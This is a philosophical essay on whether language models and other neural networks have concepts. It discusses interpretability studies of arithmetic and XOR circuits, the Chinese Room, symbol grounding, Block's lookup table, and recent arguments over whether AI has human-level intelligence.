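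In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from the left, so it needs the carry into each column before it has written the digits to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. Measured in hundreds, they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry into the hundreds column is the whole part, 1.

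Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations vary smoothly with quantities like 1.51 instead of recording only the whole-number carry. Most errors were off by one, and they clustered near whole numbers, where a slight disturbance could turn 0.98 into a carry of 1. Pushing the activations toward a higher carry changed the digit, and a smaller push was enough near a threshold. The column sums read from the activations were more accurate than the carries. Combining those column sums with the true carry gave 96 per cent correct digits, while combining the true column sum with the carry read from the activations gave 90.5 per cent.

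Feser's claim that material things only approximate the forms mathematicians describe fits this model rather well. But the calculator's adding circuit carries exactly, so not every machine is limited to approximation. Small networks may be able to do better too. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports one that learned multiplication and explicitly represented each carry once the output had spaces between its digits.

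Qwen3-4B's errors also bear on Kripke's claim that malfunction isn't a physical property. They cluster around the thresholds where addition requires a new carry, and a single estimate of noise predicts them fairly well. One could still say that the model correctly computes some strange function that departs from the sum in those places, but addition plus noise is a much simpler description of what it does. This doesn't refute Kripke's sceptic, who will ask why simplicity should settle what counts as an error, but it gives a defender of Lewis something to measure.

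### Many explanations of one network

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that the trouble with carries casts doubt on the addition circuits found so far. These circuits may not be unique, or may be incidental to what the models do.

Different networks can add in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms for modular addition, but it proposes that one abstract algorithm covers them. Whether two such networks are organisationally equivalent depends on how much detail we count. It would be more troubling if several algorithms fitted a single network.

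In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found this in tiny networks trained on XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85. They then asked which logic gate each unit in a circuit could be. Suppose a unit's activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many inputs are 1. If we count anything above 0.5 as "on", the unit is an or-gate. If we count only what is above 1.5, it is an and-gate. Choices like this gave an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. (They didn't count swapping 0 and 1, so the ambiguity between and-gates and or-gates that comes from relabelling voltages is extra.)

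They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

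These totals somewhat overstate the problem, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they put the same algorithm in different places. A network might run the same algorithm twice. But such repetition can't explain why some units can be interpreted as either of two different gates.

### Any algorithm in any network

The second of these searches relies on causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Take the sentence "Ann and Bob found a key, and Bob gave it to", which should continue with "Ann". An algorithm might record whether the giver was named first or second, then pick the other person. To test whether a network does this, researchers run it on two sentences and copy the part of the activations thought to hold this record from one run into the other. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should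 change just as the algorithm's would. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

Somebody has to say which part of the activations holds the record, and this takes a mapping between network and algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. Their theorem assumes that

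- the possible inputs can be listed one by one;
- every layer preserves all the information about the input;
- every layer has states that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network gets the task right.

Roughly, a mapping that can recover the whole input from the activations can also compute what the algorithm would do with that input, and then select activations that make the network give that answer. In that case, the mapping is doing the computation attributed to the network.

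Sutter and colleagues found that this happened in experiments even without the last assumption. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about the key. Only the larger models learned the task, but with a complicated mapping, models of every size reached essentially 100 per cent interchange accuracy before any training, when their weights were still random.

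### Does a limit on the mapping help?

The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate the coordinates of the activations but can't do much computing themselves. With this restriction, random networks no longer passed. The 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect match only when fully trained, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task.

Requiring linearity doesn't make the answer unique, though. The logic gates in the XOR network came from just cut-offs on single units. Linearity also needs a justification, and Sutter and colleagues admit they can't give a formal one. If linearity means that every feature must be a single straight direction, it would exclude the circles in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, which are among the better-supported findings about how models add.

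Another possible limit is to require that the mapping work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their complicated mapping on names it hadn't been trained on, it did badly. This requirement seems better than linearity, because it doesn't presuppose how networks store information, and a mapping that only memorised its examples will fail it. But nobody has shown that it rules out all but one algorithm.

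### Is this what the philosophers meant?

Kripke and Ross asked which function a machine computes when its finite behaviour fits many functions. XOR has only four cases and the tiny networks got them all right, so we know which function they compute on those inputs. We don't know *how* they compute it. Someone could answer Kripke's sceptic completely and still have 45,543 interpretations to choose from. Even after settling on one algorithm, they might not know what its symbols stand for.

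Dillard objected that Ross had confused our ignorance of what a process does with indefiniteness in the process. Méloux and colleagues weren't ignorant of anything physical, since they had every weight and could run every input, yet their criteria still didn't pick out one algorithm. This gives Ross some support, but it shows only that those criteria are too weak. Other physical facts might do better. Some descriptions also failed. For example, a memorised table is a bad description of the fully trained modular network, because deleting everything except five frequencies would have ruined such a table.

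Sutter and colleagues' result is a bigger problem for the functional view. If a system has a concept whenever some mapping matches its states to the right algorithm, then networks with random weights have concepts too. People who hold the functional view must therefore say which mappings count, and justify their choice by more than the silly results the other mappings give.

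## Can a system that learns only from text have concepts of what the text is about?

Many critics think that a language model's symbols stand for nothing, whatever algorithm it runs. A model learns which tokens tend to follow the word "coconut", and it could apparently do so without any connection to coconuts. On this view, it learns the form of language but not its meaning. Philosophers call whatever would supply the missing connection "grounding".

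### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument of this kind comes from John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Roger Schank's group at Yale had written a program that answered questions about stories. In one type, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he hadn't eaten the hamburger, although that wasn't in the story, and some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

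Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to which others, and he recognises the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the characters he hands back answers. He also answers questions about stories in English, and from outside, both sets of answers look as good as a native speaker's. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. In following the rulebook, he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

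Searle says this argument applies to organisational equivalence as well as output equivalence, because a person could follow any program's formal steps without understanding anything. The argument also covers neural networks, since a language model's steps are mostly multiplications and additions, which a person could do by hand with enough paper and time.

The usual answer to Searle's Chinese room argument, called the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system of Searle, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle responds that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

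This doesn't quite follow. One computer can simulate another, and a document can be open on the simulated machine but not on the machine running it. In the same way, something in Searle might understand Chinese although Searle doesn't. His better answer to this version is to compare the two systems in his head. The English one connects "hamburger" with hamburgers, while the Chinese one connects "squiggle squiggle" only with "squoggle squoggle". A defender of the systems reply has to explain what else connects the Chinese symbols with hamburgers.

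A computer might have concepts of what its text is about if it controlled a robot that could see hamburgers through a camera and pick them up. Searle replies that he could take the computer's place inside the robot. The camera's signals would reach him as more Chinese characters, and some of the characters he handed out would move the robot's arms, but he wouldn't know either of these things. But this reply again assumes that if the man inside doesn't understand, nothing does.

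### Searle and the immaterial intellect

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle relies on the claims that syntax isn't enough for semantics and that brains cause minds. Ross and Feser could accept the first claim. Like Feser, Searle thinks that symbols in a computer have only the meanings that programmers and users give them.

Anyone who accepts Searle's view of understanding has to reject the argument that nothing material can grasp a universal. Searle says a machine could obviously think, since our brains are machines and they think. He compares understanding to photosynthesis, a physical process that might or might not be possible with a different chemistry. If neurons produce understanding by physical means, and what people understand includes universals, then something material can grasp a universal.

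Searle's argument doesn't rely on universality. Aquinas accepted that the bodily senses can perceive a particular horse, and on his account a robot could perhaps do the same. On Searle's account, the robot can't think about even one particular hamburger. He therefore denies more to computers than the argument from universality does, and grants more to brains.

Searle says little about what neurons have that programs lack. He imagines a network of water pipes in which every valve corresponds to a connection in a Chinese speaker's brain, and he finds it absurd to think that the pipes understand Chinese. He says they lack the brain's causal power to produce understanding. Until someone identifies that power, nobody can check whether a chip lacks it.

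### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, and not just for the people who read its output. His example was learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Learning it this way as a second language would be very hard, though codebreakers have done similar things using a language they already knew. Learning it as a first language seems impossible, because every definition would lead only to more characters. Harnad added that having all of Chinese literature wouldn't help. A network that learns only from text is in roughly the same situation.

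Unlike Searle, Harnad proposed a remedy. The system forms copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. It then filters these copies, keeping only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things it might confuse with them, and attaches the name "horse" to the result. If it has learned "stripes" in the same way, it can combine the two names into "zebra = horse with stripes" and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. Most words could get their meaning this way, from combinations of a smaller set of words grounded in the senses.

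Harnad's order, from image to kind to definition, is much like Aquinas's, but a neural network performs the middle step. His argument therefore supports networks with senses. It has the same weakness as the method of finding a direction for "triangle", because the filter keeps whatever separates horses from the other things in the sample. Harnad also admits that a system with all of a person's abilities might still lack subjective meaning.

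### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller applied the problem to language models. Their *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) defines meaning as a relation between expressions and what people want to communicate with them, and argues that nobody can learn this relation from the expressions alone.

In their example, two English speakers are alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict one castaway's replies to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies to one castaway in the other's place. It manages small talk well. When she sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because messages with similar words used to get that reply. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some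 sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" with the things they refer to.

Bender and Koller's argument is easier to test than Searle's, because they predict that the octopus will eventually fail to pass as human, whereas Searle assumes that his room's answers are perfect. They put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears. This doesn't strictly refute the prediction, because current models usually learn from more than raw text, but the advice seems unlikely to depend on the extra training.

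Bender and Koller considered the objection that the octopus might succeed if it had enough text. They answered that people keep finding new things to say, so it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But memorising is not the only way to succeed. The small network that learned addition on a 113-hour clock memorised answers at first and later learned to calculate them.

Another of Bender and Koller's examples weakens their argument. Suppose a model learns from all the Java programs on GitHub, without ever seeing one run, and we then ask it what a program will output. Bender and Koller think this is plainly unfair, because the necessary information is missing. They concede that the code includes unit tests, short passages stating what a program should return for a given input, but say the developers would have to equip the model to interpret them. That may be unnecessary. If a test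 states that an adding program returns 12 for the inputs 7 and 5, one way for the model to predict the 12 is to add the inputs.

Text also contains real instances of some universals. The octopus can find three words in a message, the same word twice, or one word before another, so it has direct access to number, repetition and order. It has no such access to coconuts, and if it were shown a coconut and a mango, its skill with the words wouldn't help it tell which was which. This part of the argument seems right, but it means a text-only system is worse off with some concepts than with others.

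### Why the critics are still unconvinced

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, restate the argument in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the arrows between them. They draw two routes from a person's question to statements about the world. The person either consults texts and interprets them, or prompts a model and interprets its output. A separate arrow, for experience, connects people directly with the world, which the model lacks. The model does well because the people who wrote its training text had already connected words with things. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it.

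They also define hallucination in these terms. For a question $h$, a model is sound if

$$P_{AI}(h) \subseteq P_{human}(h)$$

that is, if its output contains only statements that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable texts. By this standard, a support chatbot for the payments company Klarna failed when it gave correct advice about writing Python code, because the company's documents contain nothing about Python. The formula measures agreement with texts, which is useful for judging a support chatbot but isn't the same as truth.

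The mathematics doesn't support Floridi and colleagues' main conclusion, since the model lacks an arrow to the world only because they didn't draw one. They left it out on the grounds that a model learns that people *say* Paris is the capital of France, not that it is. Most people also learned that Paris is the capital from other people's sentences, but they have experienced other things, such as streets and government buildings, from which they can build up an idea of a capital, much as Harnad's learner builds up "zebra".

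Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, argues that a model can learn a valid rule without insight, by which he means understanding why something is true. He accepts that a model can learn modus ponens ("if P then Q; P; so Q"). But the same training method applied to bad examples would have taught it a fallacy, so he thinks the model is right only by accident, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. He adds that a student who has followed the proof of the rule will keep to it after months of bad arguments, whereas a model will lose it if we retrain it on them.

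A stopped clock is a poor comparison, because it always shows the same time, while a model's rule depends on its examples. Even a working clock would be wrong if set wrongly. Retraining a model also isn't much like giving it bad arguments, since retraining changes its weights directly. A fairer test would present fallacies to the model in a conversation and check whether it still followed the rule.

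A model can also write out a short explanation of why modus ponens works. P and Q can each be true or false, which gives four cases. "If P then Q" and "P" are both true in only one of them, and Q is true in that case too. Menuge would say that the model doesn't understand this explanation, relying on Searle's argument that handling symbols isn't understanding. But he goes further than Searle, because he thinks these limits apply to any purely physical system, including a brain.

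He also asks how a physical machine could have access to logical rules, which aren't in space or time and can't interact with it. But if logical rules don't act on anything, they don't act on an immaterial soul either.

In *Syntax, Semantics, Soul* (Catholic World Report, 2026), the scientist Robert Kurland returns to the Chinese Room and argues that a language model's billions of parameters are still only a rulebook, however large. If Searle's argument works at all, Kurland is right, because the argument doesn't depend on the rulebook's size or who wrote it. Kurland also points out that Searle didn't believe in an immaterial soul.

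Kurland thinks almost fifty years without agreement suggest that logic and experiment alone can't settle the matter. In Kurland's view, each side starts from metaphysical principles, and we should ask which principles explain the most. But the long disagreement is weak evidence that logic and experiment aren't enough, because people also disagree for decades over questions that evidence eventually settles. Kurland also agrees with Ross and Feser that a computer doesn't even have syntax, because its switches stand for 0 and 1 only by convention. This seems to conflict with the Chinese Room argument, which assumes that computers manipulate symbols according to rules.

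### Meaning as a role

Harnad, Bender and Koller all assume that words get their meaning, directly or indirectly, from the things they refer to. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that this is generally true. We understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist. We also understand "postage stamp", although no list of stamps we have seen could settle what counts as one. Stamps could be made of glass or be bigger than a house, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that a stamp is, very roughly, something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. On their view, the concept consists in its relations to payment, letters and delivery.

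This is a version of the functional view, and it suits universals well because the role covers stamps that nobody has yet imagined. It also implies that we can't tell whether a network has a concept just from its training data or design, and that we have to look at how its inner states relate to one another. A network could learn the right relations from text because people used their concepts to write it, much as we can learn about gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them.

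The examples don't show that a whole language could do without reference, though. "Stamp" may get its meaning from "letter" and "pay", but those words might still need a connection to things, as "horse" and "stripes" do in Harnad's example. Floridi and colleagues object similarly that human conceptual roles are themselves grounded in experience and social practice.

Another difficulty is that the same pattern of relations can fit more than one set of things. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means "and" if it interacts in the right way with the symbols for "true" and "false". But, as with the gates in an adding circuit, we could exchange "true" with "false" and "and" with "or" throughout without changing any of the interactions. Most of language is less symmetrical than logic, which reduces this problem. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which researchers matched the words of two languages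 using only the relations among words in each. This is Harnad's second-language case, and it shows how much information the relations contain. It doesn't solve his first-language case, since a system could pair every French word with an English one without connecting either to anything else.

They also cite studies of colour in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the pattern of similarities between colours, and other language models needed only a few examples to match their colour words to actual colours. If this holds beyond colour, text supplies most of the structure of concepts, and a little contact with the world fixes what they refer to. Piantadosi and Hill could accept that, because they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They would say the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, just as people lacked part of the concept of water before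 they knew it was H₂O.

### Reference at second hand

You can talk about Napoleon without having met him. Kripke proposed that a name refers to a person through a chain of speakers that leads back to that person. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes how philosophers have extended this theory to language models. Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that the words in a model's training text already have histories of referring to things, so the text is more than a collection of shapes. Koch argued in 2025 that a model's own use of a name can continue the chain of speakers.

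This is a good reply to the view that reference always needs direct contact. But it doesn't show that the system has concepts, since the word "Napoleon" in a printed book also refers to Napoleon, and the book has no concept of him. Klima could accept the argument, since he allows that information in a computer can be universal secondhand, through human concepts.

Rhee agrees that a chain of use isn't enough and asks how a model uses what it inherits. A competent speaker distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accepts corrections and keeps to the topic. Rhee thinks training can turn such patterns of use into stable numerical relations that guide what a model writes. He calls the result a derivative form of reference but doesn't claim it amounts to human understanding.

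### Feedback, cameras and tools

Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose account Rhee also discusses, set two teleosemantic conditions for grounding. An inner state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have been selected because it carries that information. They suggest that training on human feedback can meet the second condition, because people reward a model for describing the world accurately.

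People reward answers that *seem* right to them, so training could preserve an internal state because it tracks what raters like, just as a structure in a dog's brain may represent anything that tastes like meat, not just meat. This problem is smaller if the reward depends on whether a program runs or a robot picks up a cup.

Images connect a model to the world more directly than text does. Floridi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a model predicted a word more easily when it was given a matching scene, and the improvement was larger than the pairing of words in the training data would explain. Disabling some of the parts that passed on information about the scene made the predictions worse. Floridi and colleagues reply that the model has only learned to match words with pixels, which are also representations. But a photograph of a coconut depends on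 the coconut itself rather than on an author's beliefs about coconuts.

Floridi and colleagues extend their reply to robots, which they say process sensor data but lack the experience that people have. The human brain also receives only signals from the eyes, so the difference must lie in the experience. That would make this an argument about consciousness, and it would no longer matter much whether a system learned from text. They leave open whether a much richer connection with the world could one day be enough.

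Many current models take images as well as text, and agents built on them can search the web, run programs and act on the results. Harnad's dictionary analogy fits such a system poorly if its words are properly connected to its images. Bender and Koller say that a system might learn meaning from photographs or from interaction, so their argument doesn't cover these systems. Floridi and colleagues treat whatever an agent gets from its tools as more text to consult. That is fair for a web page somebody wrote, but less fair for an error message from a program the agent has just written, because no author had already described that outcome.

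Searle's argument, by contrast, applies to all these systems if it applies to any, because pictures and error messages reach the network as numbers, and the man in his Chinese room could do the calculations by hand.

### What comes to mind for "justice"

Images help less with abstract concepts such as justice, which can't be photographed. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) compared how people and 21 language models respond to abstract words in *The Grounding Gap*. They gave the models the same instructions people had received in two earlier studies, which were to list whatever properties, situations or associations came to mind.

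In the first experiment, Chlapanis and colleagues asked for four properties of each of 293 nouns. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and mere word association. The researchers calculated what share of each noun's answers fell into each category, then measured whether the shares rose and fell from noun to noun in the same way for models and people. On this measure, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

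| Task | Best model | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties, first experiment | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties, second experiment | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating words on given dimensions | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states less. They resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models didn't reliably do better. When people re-sorted the answers of three leading models, the scores hardly changed.

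Models came much closer to people on the rating task, where they scored 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality. Larger models came closer still. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside Google's Gemma models that tracked some of these dimensions, and strengthening such a feature made the model list more properties of that type. The information seems to be in the models, but they use it less when nobody asks for it.

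The size of the gap should be interpreted with care. The human ceiling comes from comparing groups of people, so it doesn't show how well a single person would match everyone else. The answers in the first experiment came from a German study, while the models worked with English translations. Learning from text alone also can't fully explain the gap, since some of the tested models also learn from images.

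It is harder to say what the gap means for concepts, because what comes to mind first is a poor test of which concept someone has. A judge and a prisoner may think of very different things when they hear "justice", but they can still disagree about whether a prison sentence is just, which they couldn't do if they had different concepts.

Some psychologists think that feelings and bodily experiences are part of what an abstract word means. If so, the models have a different concept of justice, or only part of ours. Piantadosi and Hill's theory could lead to the same conclusion, since a concept's role might include these associations. But if every difference in role made a different concept, hardly any two people would share a concept. Piantadosi and Hill need to say which relations matter. For justice, the relations to fairness, desert and law seem more important than a remembered feeling.

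The gap gives little support to defenders of the difference-in-kind view either. They insist that a concept isn't an image or a feeling, so on their view a system that lacks human feelings about justice could still have the concept. Aquinas thought that people need images to think, but not that everyone needs the same ones.

A better test would be whether a model agrees with people about which acts are just, draws the right conclusions from calling them just, and can do this for acts unlike any in its training text. Listing the same associations as people is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing this test. Experiments with invented languages test a similar ability, because the training text can't already contain the answers.

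## Is matching what a mind can do enough for having concepts?

Suppose a model passed that test by agreeing with people about which acts are just and drawing the right conclusions, even about acts unlike any in its training text. Some people would say it had the concept of justice, and others that it only behaved as if it did. Anyone who holds the functional view has to say whether having the concept is different from behaving as if one has it.

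### Judging by what others do

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine in one room and a person in another for a fixed time. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

Turing defended the imitation game by pointing out that we have little besides behaviour to tell us whether other people think. You can't inspect a stranger's thoughts, but you credit her with the concept of a triangle once she picks out triangles and reasons about them sensibly. Turing called this the polite convention that everyone thinks. The philosopher Michael Dummett later made a similar claim about language. He wrote that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with knowing what words mean "with as much right" as we credit a human, even if its inner mechanisms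 were entirely different. Ned Block quotes this claim in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) in order to criticise it.

Critics can answer that we don't judge strangers by behaviour alone, because we also know that they are human and learned their words much as we did. That is true, but we can recognise this likeness without knowing anything about brains. Aristotle could presumably tell which of his pupils understood geometry, even though he thought the brain cooled the blood.

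A more serious problem is that evidence for something isn't the thing itself. Smoke is good evidence of fire, but a smoke machine produces it without fire. We may be able to use Turing's convention to decide when to credit a machine with concepts and still not know what having them consists in.

### The same state in different materials

The functional view does explain what having a concept consists in, and its defenders usually argue that the same mental state can occur in different materials, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Some early materialists identified each kind of mental state with one kind of brain state, such as pain with the firing of certain nerve fibres. Hilary Putnam objected in the 1960s that an octopus can presumably feel pain too, although its nervous system is very unlike ours. If people and octopuses can be in the same mental state, that state can't be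 a kind of human brain state.

The argument doesn't require anything immaterial. In 1972 Block and Fodor distinguished type physicalism from token physicalism. Type physicalism is the claim that each *kind* of mental state is a kind of physical state. Token physicalism is the weaker claim that each individual mental state is some physical state. Under token physicalism, every thought about triangles could be physical even if those thoughts had no physical feature in common, just as corner-counters made of brass and silicon have none.

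But octopuses have neurons, and it is a large step from them to silicon. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely if AI continues on its current path, and more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. His subject is consciousness, so someone could agree with him and still think that a chip can have concepts, unless having a concept requires being conscious. Many critics of AI assume that it does, but few argue for it.

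### Block's lookup table

Turing's test has a human judge, and human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, and a version of it takes only about two hundred lines of code. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might return "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

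Block therefore removed the judge. He granted for the sake of argument that somebody could define a "sensible" reply, and considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. The word "capacity" lets the view count people as intelligent even if they are paralysed or pretend to be stupid. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

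The machine can work because there is a limit to how much anyone can type in an hour, so there are only finitely many one-hour conversations. A huge team of programmers writes down every conversation in which one side talks sensibly, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth.

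Nobody could build this table. If the judge had only 1,000 possible sentences at each turn and took 20 turns, it would need about 10<sup>60</sup> branches, billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. That doesn't matter to Block, because he is attacking a definition, which has to cover possible cases as well as actual ones. He also thinks the trick would work for a robot. If its eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, it can receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each.

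Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that exact point in that conversation. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so the brilliance of his play comes entirely from them.

Block argues that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, much as a child's intelligence is the child's despite the parents' efforts. His view therefore doesn't imply that every program's intelligence belongs to its programmers. A neural network is more like this machine than like the table, since nobody wrote its answer to a new question. Even the network that began by memorising sums on a 113-hour clock later learned to calculate them.

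The table's programmers may have written millions of sensible replies about triangles, but the machine contains nothing about triangles that it uses in all of them. To correct a mistake about triangles, the programmers would have to find and rewrite every entry that contains it, whereas a person who learns something new about triangles can change her answers to many questions at once. Most functionalists therefore require more than matching outputs for having a concept. They take a concept's role to include some of the steps between question and answer.

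They can't require a mind to be organised exactly like a human one, though. Block imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, publish in their journals and enjoy their films. Then psychologists from both planets discover that Martian minds work by different steps. One species might draw inferences directly from sentences of its ordinary language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. His table shows that some ways of producing sensible replies don't count as intelligence, but more than one other way still could.

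He says little about where to draw the line. The table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which he suspects has to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits he wishes he could say more. The functional view has the same gap. Without an account of which steps matter, it settles the case of the table but leaves every case between the table and us uncertain.

Block himself has doubts about functionalism. He describes a body that looks and acts like a person's but contains a crowd of tiny operators, who together reproduce the whole pattern of causes and effects among a person's mental states. He doubts that it would have a mind. The lookup table undermines a common functionalist reply, that inner differences don't matter if they make no difference to behaviour. But functionalists can still reply that the crowd has the right organisation and the table doesn't.

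### Does AI already have human-level intelligence?

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published an argument that applies Turing's convention to existing language models. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, in many fields and with more than superficial skill.
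2. This is a functional property, so a system can have it in any material and without copying the organisation of a human mind.
3. We decide whether a person has it by accumulating evidence, and no single test is decisive.
4. By the same evidence, the leading language models have it.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues held that the models already met the first two, and very few people meet the third. AI has since produced results in mathematics that arguably belong in the third tier. In a passage that Daily Nous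 quotes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they wrote that the conclusion is straightforward once we avoid "anthropocentric biases".

This argument is hard to reject as a claim about evidence, because anyone who rejects it has to explain why the same performance counts as evidence for a student but not for a model. As a definition, step 1 has the weakness Block found in Turing's test, since his lookup table could do every conversational task on the list.

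### Feser's reply

*No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Feser 2026) raises several objections to the definition. One is that it is circular if a "cognitive" task just means one that requires intelligence. This is a minor problem, since Chen and colleagues could list the tasks instead, and their tiers partly do so.

He also says the definition is too broad, because a mere simulation would satisfy it. Someone who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to show that he has found gold rather than pyrite, or fool's gold. Feser and Block agree on this, and they seem to be right. But the comparison doesn't fully support Feser's view. A miner can tell gold from pyrite with a further test, such as weighing his find, because gold is nearly four times as dense. Feser thinks a machine could pass any number of tests and still have no intelligence.

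His third objection is that skill in mathematics, language and science is an effect of intelligence, not its essence. He gives the example of water, which is clear and liquid at room temperature but is water because of its chemical composition. Heavy water looks the same but has a different composition. The example is awkward for him because heavy water's molecules have the same structure, with a heavier form of hydrogen, and chemists usually call it a kind of water. The difference still matters, since an animal that drank only heavy water would eventually die. A functionalist might say that a network with the right structure is related to a brain roughly as heavy water is to ordinary water.

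For Feser, the essence of intelligence is a set of connected capacities for forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. If so, whether AI is intelligent depends on whether it has universal concepts. But these are capacities too, and a functionalist can accept all of them and look for inner steps that carry them out. Feser argues that mathematical skill can't be the essence of intelligence because immaturity or brain damage can block it. A reader of his blog pointed out that the same conditions can also block abstraction and logical reasoning.

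The philosopher Tim Crane, whom Arnold (2026) interviewed for *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, denies that intelligence has a hidden nature. He thinks "intelligent" is a term of evaluation, like "moral" or "rational". People can think unintelligently, and someone who is hopeless at logic may be very perceptive about other people. On his view, there is therefore no single scale that runs from a bacterium up to the philosopher David Chalmers. If Crane is right, intelligence has no nature for Chen and colleagues to measure or for Feser to define. They would still disagree about concepts, because saying that someone has the concept of a triangle doesn't evaluate them.

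### Stage magic

Feser's main argument compares AI to the stage magicians Penn and Teller. However good their tricks get, we know they aren't doing magic, because sleight of hand and illusion can only produce the appearance of it. Feser says the same of AI, because its algorithms respond to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings. More data can stop a program from making mistakes with a word like "love", but he thinks this only makes the illusion more convincing. He regards his argument as a simple conceptual point about AI's methods, so he sees no need to weigh it against Chen and colleagues' position as a rival explanation of the evidence.

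The point about magic is simple because "magic" means doing things by other than natural means, so a trick that uses a hidden compartment isn't magic. But "thinking" doesn't obviously mean doing something by other than computational means. Feser believes that computation can't amount to thought, but he needs his other arguments to establish this, since the comparison with magic only illustrates it.

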